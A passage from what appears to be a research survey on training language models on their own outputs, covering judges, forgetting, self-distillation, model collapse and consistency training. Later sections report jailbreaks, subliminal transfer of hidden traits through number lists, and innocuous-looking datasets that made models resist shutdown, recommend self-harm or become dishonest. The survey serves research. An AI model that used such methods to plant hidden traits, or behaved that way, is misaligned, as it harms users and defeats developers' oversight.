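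There is better evidence for using human judgments, even a small number of them. Most of the improvement in Yuan and colleagues' judge came from 1,630 examples selected using volunteers' rankings. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share, and choosing how to combine the judges' votes before applying them to new data. If a person audits 100 accepted answers, the margin of error is about 8 points for a set that is 79% right and 5 points for one that is 92% right, which is usually enough to tell the two judges in the example apart. However, the auditor has to look the answers up rather than go by how convincing they sound.

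The evidence is strongest for judging answers against reference answers or retrieved documents, at least for facts. Tian and colleagues' model kept more true claims when they ranked biographies by support in Wikipedia than when they ranked them by the model's own confidence. A judge with the town's records in its prompt can reject "Smith" even if it would have written "Smith" itself. Greenblatt's variant with retrieved passages was meant to achieve this. The records help only with facts they cover, and a judge that has them still accepts lucky guesses.

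Without such evidence, even a completely separate judge can't correct an error that both it and the writer learned from the same text. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model or family for judging and excluding it from the systems under test, but warns that the bias may survive because different models' training data overlap. Two companies may build their models independently and still train them on many of the same web pages. If those pages repeat the claim that coughing stops a heart attack, the writer will assert it and the judge will agree. More judges trained on the same pages would also agree, which would make the claim look more convincing without providing any new evidence for it.

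## What else changes when a model trains on its own outputs

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model also uses for other tasks. Training a model to decline questions about mayors it can't name could make it worse at chemistry, even if no training example mentions chemistry. Side effects like this depend partly on who wrote the training text, and a model's own text has some advantages unrelated to whether its claims are true.

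### Why familiar text changes a model less

One step of SFT pushes up a target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token at 95% gets a push of 0.05, while a token at 1% gets a push of 0.99, about twenty times as strong. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens it gives high probability, so training on them changes it little. If a contractor states the same fact in words the model would rarely choose, the model has to change to fit the wording as well as the fact.

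If a model samples answers from its own probabilities and trains on all of them, the pushes cancel out on average:

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Here the sum runs over every possible answer y, and ∇ gives the direction training would move the weights. Apart from chance drift, the model learns nothing until someone selects among its answers. This fits the FLAME experiments, where biographies became more accurate only after a fact-checker picked out the better ones.

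Selection moves the model, but not very far. Suppose a model names the right mayor in 40% of its answers, in various wordings, and a contractor's preferred wording makes up 1% of its answers. A model that ends up giving only its own correct answers, in their old proportions, has moved a distance of

KL(new ‖ old) = −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.9

while a model that always gives the contractor's sentence has moved −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the smallest such distance of any policy that is always right. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest fully correct policy that the model can represent.

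They also tested whether this distance affects forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL, and measured its scores on unrelated benchmarks. As the model got better at the new task, those scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

To find out why, the researchers used a much smaller network that had learned to recognize digits and items of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The distance KL(old ‖ new), measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse distance, which the proof concerns, accounted for 93%, and the size of the weight change accounted for at most 58%. The link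 was weaker in the language models, at 71%.

RL isn't essential for limiting forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's own outputs, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also matched RL's results. Text from another source can therefore be safe to train on if the model already assigns it high probability. On the chemistry questions, a simple loop in which the model sampled answers and trained only on the correct ones did about as well as full RL, so learning from wrong answers doesn't explain RL's advantage either.

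The study covers models of moderate size and doesn't explain why moving away on a new task should damage old abilities. One possible explanation is the interference between similar representations that Kaplan and colleagues found.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

Selecting correct samples works only if the model sometimes produces one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use an expert's answer without making the model copy it. A student copy of the model learns from a teacher copy that has the expert's answer in its prompt. On-Policy Self-Training also uses a student and a teacher, but the answer in the teacher's prompt comes from the model itself.

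On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt. The model with the answer in its prompt, which served as the teacher, had a distance of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary SFT. When researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with SFT.

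The method can also teach a model new facts. The researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. They tested the model on direct questions and on indirect ones, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

| | Direct questions, all details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
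| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Article in the prompt, no training | 91% | 100% |

The student learned the new facts only from a teacher that had them in its prompt, so it sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text itself. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly got rid of this by ignoring the first few tokens during training, which they call a heuristic fix. The method also took about four times as long as SFT. At 3 billion parameters it did worse than SFT, probably because small models make poor use of an example in the prompt.

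Other researchers disagree about how well self-distillation preserves old abilities. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a related method called SDPO struck a better balance between learning a programming task and retaining old abilities than either GRPO (the RL algorithm used in TruthRL) or SFT on answers written by the initial teacher. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with SDPO and GRPO on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. SDPO learned faster at first, scoring 56% on mathematics against GRPO's 45%. By the end, its mathematics score had dropped to 34%, close to its initial 33%, and its tool-use score had dropped from 49% before any training to 10%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

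In one version of SDPO, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, and that model collapsed during the third task. The teacher had acquired the student's quirks and was feeding them back to it on every token. Wang and colleagues conclude that on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, helps to explain the conflict. It covers 1,200 training runs with two models and five tasks. Learning improved as the teacher followed the student more quickly, up to a point that depended on the task and the model, and then got worse. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about moving teachers by choosing different speeds. Models learned most of the tasks best with SFT, but with most versions of self-distillation they retained more for the amount they learned.

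Two of the tasks contradicted the model's habits, for example by requiring arithmetic in base nine. On these, the student learned much more from the teacher's text than from its own. Staying close to the original model is a drawback when the developer wants to change a habit. This may also apply when a model that always answers has to learn to decline.

### A test with a new alphabet

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic change to a model. Qwen3.8-27B normally reads and writes tokens from a vocabulary of 248,320. They cut this to 384 entries, so that each token was a single byte (about one letter in English, or a third of a Chinese character), and continued training until the model could work this way. The original model wrote all the dialogue for this training. It also worded the entries in two dictionaries of Chinese characters and words, using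 facts from reference works.

The team chose the model's own dialogue because of earlier pilot runs that aimed to shorten the reasoning of other models, called Ornith. Training a model on its own current, correct outputs left accuracy unchanged at 49%. All four recipes with data from other sources lowered it by 5 to 14 points, however good the content was. In a separate pilot, training the model to predict other people's prompts as well as its own replies made its predictions of code 26% worse, but training it only on the replies avoided this damage.

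This is a narrow basis for a general rule. The main pilot had one goal, shorter reasoning, and compared one successful recipe with four others on one line of models. The successful recipe also kept only correct answers, which may have helped. The conversion can't confirm the rule, because 54% of the text the byte model learned to predict was human-written Wikipedia. When the finished model answered without reasoning first, it matched the original within the margin of error on four of seven tests, but lost 4 to 6 points on a Chinese exam and a test of following instructions. It also got worse at recalling the pronunciation and stroke count of Chinese characters.

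Zhang and colleagues add that outputs from just one training stage earlier no longer worked as the model's own.

### Answers that go out of date

A fixed set of training answers goes out of date. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In specification staleness, the developer changes the rules for good answers, but the training answers still follow the old ones. One example is the older harm labels that rewarded evasive replies, described in the section on judges. In capability staleness, an older and weaker model wrote the answers, so training a newer model on them makes it worse. Refusal datasets also go out of date, because they depend on what one version of the model knew.

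Irpan and colleagues avoided both kinds of staleness by having the current model write new answers just before training. They wanted the model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contained a misleading cue. They asked it a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, with two answers to choose from, and recorded its reply. They then added a cue, such as a user saying "I like answer A" when A was wrong, and trained the model for one pass to give its original reply to the new prompt.

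For comparison, they trained the same five models, from Google's Gemma and Gemini families, on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for an earlier study. Training on fresh answers from the models themselves worked better. All five scored higher on ordinary MMLU questions, and all but the smallest resisted the user's wrong suggestions more often. The smallest resisted them equally often with either set of answers.

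They used the same method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. They kept only the requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. On one test, the share of attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked suspicious.

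The evidence on capability staleness was mixed in this experiment. Answers from the previous generation of models sometimes worked better than fresh ones. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more of the harmless requests after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers than after training on its own. However, the older answers consistently led to lower MMLU scores. A gap of one generation may be too small to do much harm, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was far weaker than the models that learned from it.

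Irpan and colleagues argue that the method helps when rules become outdated, but they did not test this by changing a rule. Fresh answers follow a new rule only if the developer has already taught it to the model in some other way. Fresh answers also repeat the model's mistakes. If the model answers "Smith" when asked who the mayor was without a suggested name, this method trains it to keep answering "Smith" when a user correctly suggests Jones.

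### How rare cases vanish

When developers regenerate the answers for every new version of a model, each version learns from the one before it. Over many rounds, the models can lose information even if no single answer is wrong.

Imagine an archive of 100 short biographies of mayors, two of whom are women. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new biographies, each with a 2% chance of describing a woman. A second model trains only on the new biographies, then writes 100 more for a third. The chance that the first batch contains no women is

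0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

and once a batch has none, no later model can bring them back. After ten rounds, the chance that women have disappeared is about 70%. If the process continues forever, one group must eventually disappear, and the chance that it is the women is 98%. Nobody made an error or preferred men at any point. The share of women drifts up and down by chance, and it can't recover from zero.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this kind of loss model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that "indiscriminate use of model-generated content" causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. They showed this in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. Real models also learn the proportions imperfectly, and developers often sample in ways that favour likely outputs, so rare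 cases could vanish faster than in the archive.

### Keeping the originals

Women disappear from the archive because each batch replaces the last. If each new model instead trains on the original 100 biographies plus every batch so far, the two original women always remain. Each new batch is also a smaller part of the total, so chance has less effect each round. However many rounds follow, the share of women typically ends up within about one percentage point of 2%.

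*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast for real models, which no longer collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether errors grow without limit over many rounds. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, so in its experiments every synthetic example replaces a real one. A model whose errors stay bounded could still have done better with real data, and would then count as collapsed only by the second standard. *Position* (2025) adds that one well-known result shows a constant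 share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse, not that it is necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) supports this by proving that some models avoid collapse even as the real share falls towards zero, if each round has enough samples. It also constructs cases where collapse happens very quickly even though old data are kept.

The most optimistic result comes from a physics paper, *Lost in Retraining* (Roudi, 2025). It studies models in the exponential family, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. These models collapse when trained repeatedly on only their own samples, but adding a single outside data point may be enough to prevent it. According to Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse*, the finding has since appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, and the researchers don't yet know whether it holds for systems like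 ChatGPT.

Avoiding total collapse is also a weaker goal than preserving rare cases. If every round of the archive included one new record from the real world, that record would describe a woman only once in fifty rounds on average. Women could always reappear in the archive, but they might be missing for many rounds.

Most of the self-training in the earlier sections differs from indiscriminate reuse because the models started from pretraining on human text, the prompts usually came from outside, and in many cases a check removed some of the wrong answers. The collapse of a model rewarded for agreeing with itself has a different cause, since the reward actively favours the most common answer.

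A check for errors can still remove rare cases. Suppose the model writes correct biographies of men 90% of the time and of women 30% of the time, because it has read less about the women. A perfect fact-checker would then reduce the share of biographies about women from 2% to 0.7% in one round. Meta ran into a similar problem when its filter on Llama 3's code removed too many hard prompts. A developer can prevent this by fixing the number of examples for each group or topic and then spending more effort on the ones the model gets wrong.

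### Traits in lists of numbers

A training file can also teach something unintended even when each example has been checked for errors. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply containing anything other than numbers and separators. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often.

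Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but generally not when they started from different ones. A likely reason is that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which digits it writes. A student with the same weights may match those digits most easily by shifting its internal activity in the same direction, which also makes it say "cat". In a different network, the same digits may have no connection to cats. Nief and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the effect depends on the few tokens where the teacher and student would have made different predictions, and that ignoring those tokens in training eliminates it.

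A person reading the lists sees only numbers. The teacher's preference affects which of many equally ordinary numbers it chose, and a reader can't tell how likely each choice was for that model. A score used to select such data makes the problem clearer:

score = log P(answer | prompt, "you love cats") − log P(answer | prompt)

An answer might be only 5% more likely with the cat instruction than without it, a difference nobody could notice, but training on ten thousand answers that all lean the same way can still change a model. A reader can't see the probability the model assigned to each number beforehand, just as the writer in the first section couldn't see whether the model knew the mayor's name.

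In principle, any instruction that shaped the training data could leave a trace in the model trained on it, including instructions to be cautious or to deceive someone for an honesty experiment. A model that trains on its own outputs is the most exposed to this effect because it always shares its starting point with the model that wrote the data.

However, Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In open models, mainly Qwen2.5 7B, they found it only when they trained LoRA adapters, not when they trained all the weights. It was usually weak if the adapters were very small or very large, and it also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often a student mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using one size of adapter. The starting rate was 8.9%.

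| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The effect is large only when the training and test prompts match and name a model. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so the results on open models can't show whether LoRA is also responsible for the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

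### Ordinary data with unexpected effects

Subliminal learning is an extreme case, since a developer is unlikely to train an assistant on random numbers by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for datasets that read like normal training material but change a model's behaviour in another area. They mention a real case in which data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

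They automated the search. In one method, a language model wrote descriptions of possible datasets, generated about 150 prompts and answers from each, and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The language model then revised the most promising descriptions and repeated the process. Other language models judged whether the small model now showed the target behaviour, whether the data looked natural, and whether a reader could have predicted the effect from the data. In total, 6,575 datasets passed a second check by stronger judges. They covered eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm.

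The team showed machine learning researchers 64 of these datasets, chosen to range from predictable to surprising, and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was right in 86%, so the examples contain clues that people miss. A developer could use such a model to screen training files, although larger models weren't reliably better at it.

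Many of the datasets also affected models of other families and sizes, so their effects, unlike those of the number lists, can't depend entirely on a shared starting model. Having a different model write the training data would therefore not remove the risk.

The collection isn't evidence of how common such side effects are, because the team searched for them deliberately. The threshold for including a dataset was also fairly low, so some of the effects may be small. The behaviour had to appear in at least three test responses, and at a rate above the upper end of the margin of error around its original rate.

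A developer can test a trained model only for behaviours that someone has thought of. If the model was trained on refusals it wrote itself, that means testing honesty, flattery and general ability as well as refusals. It also helps to compare the model with a copy trained on ordinary answers, as Anthropic did in its honesty experiments.
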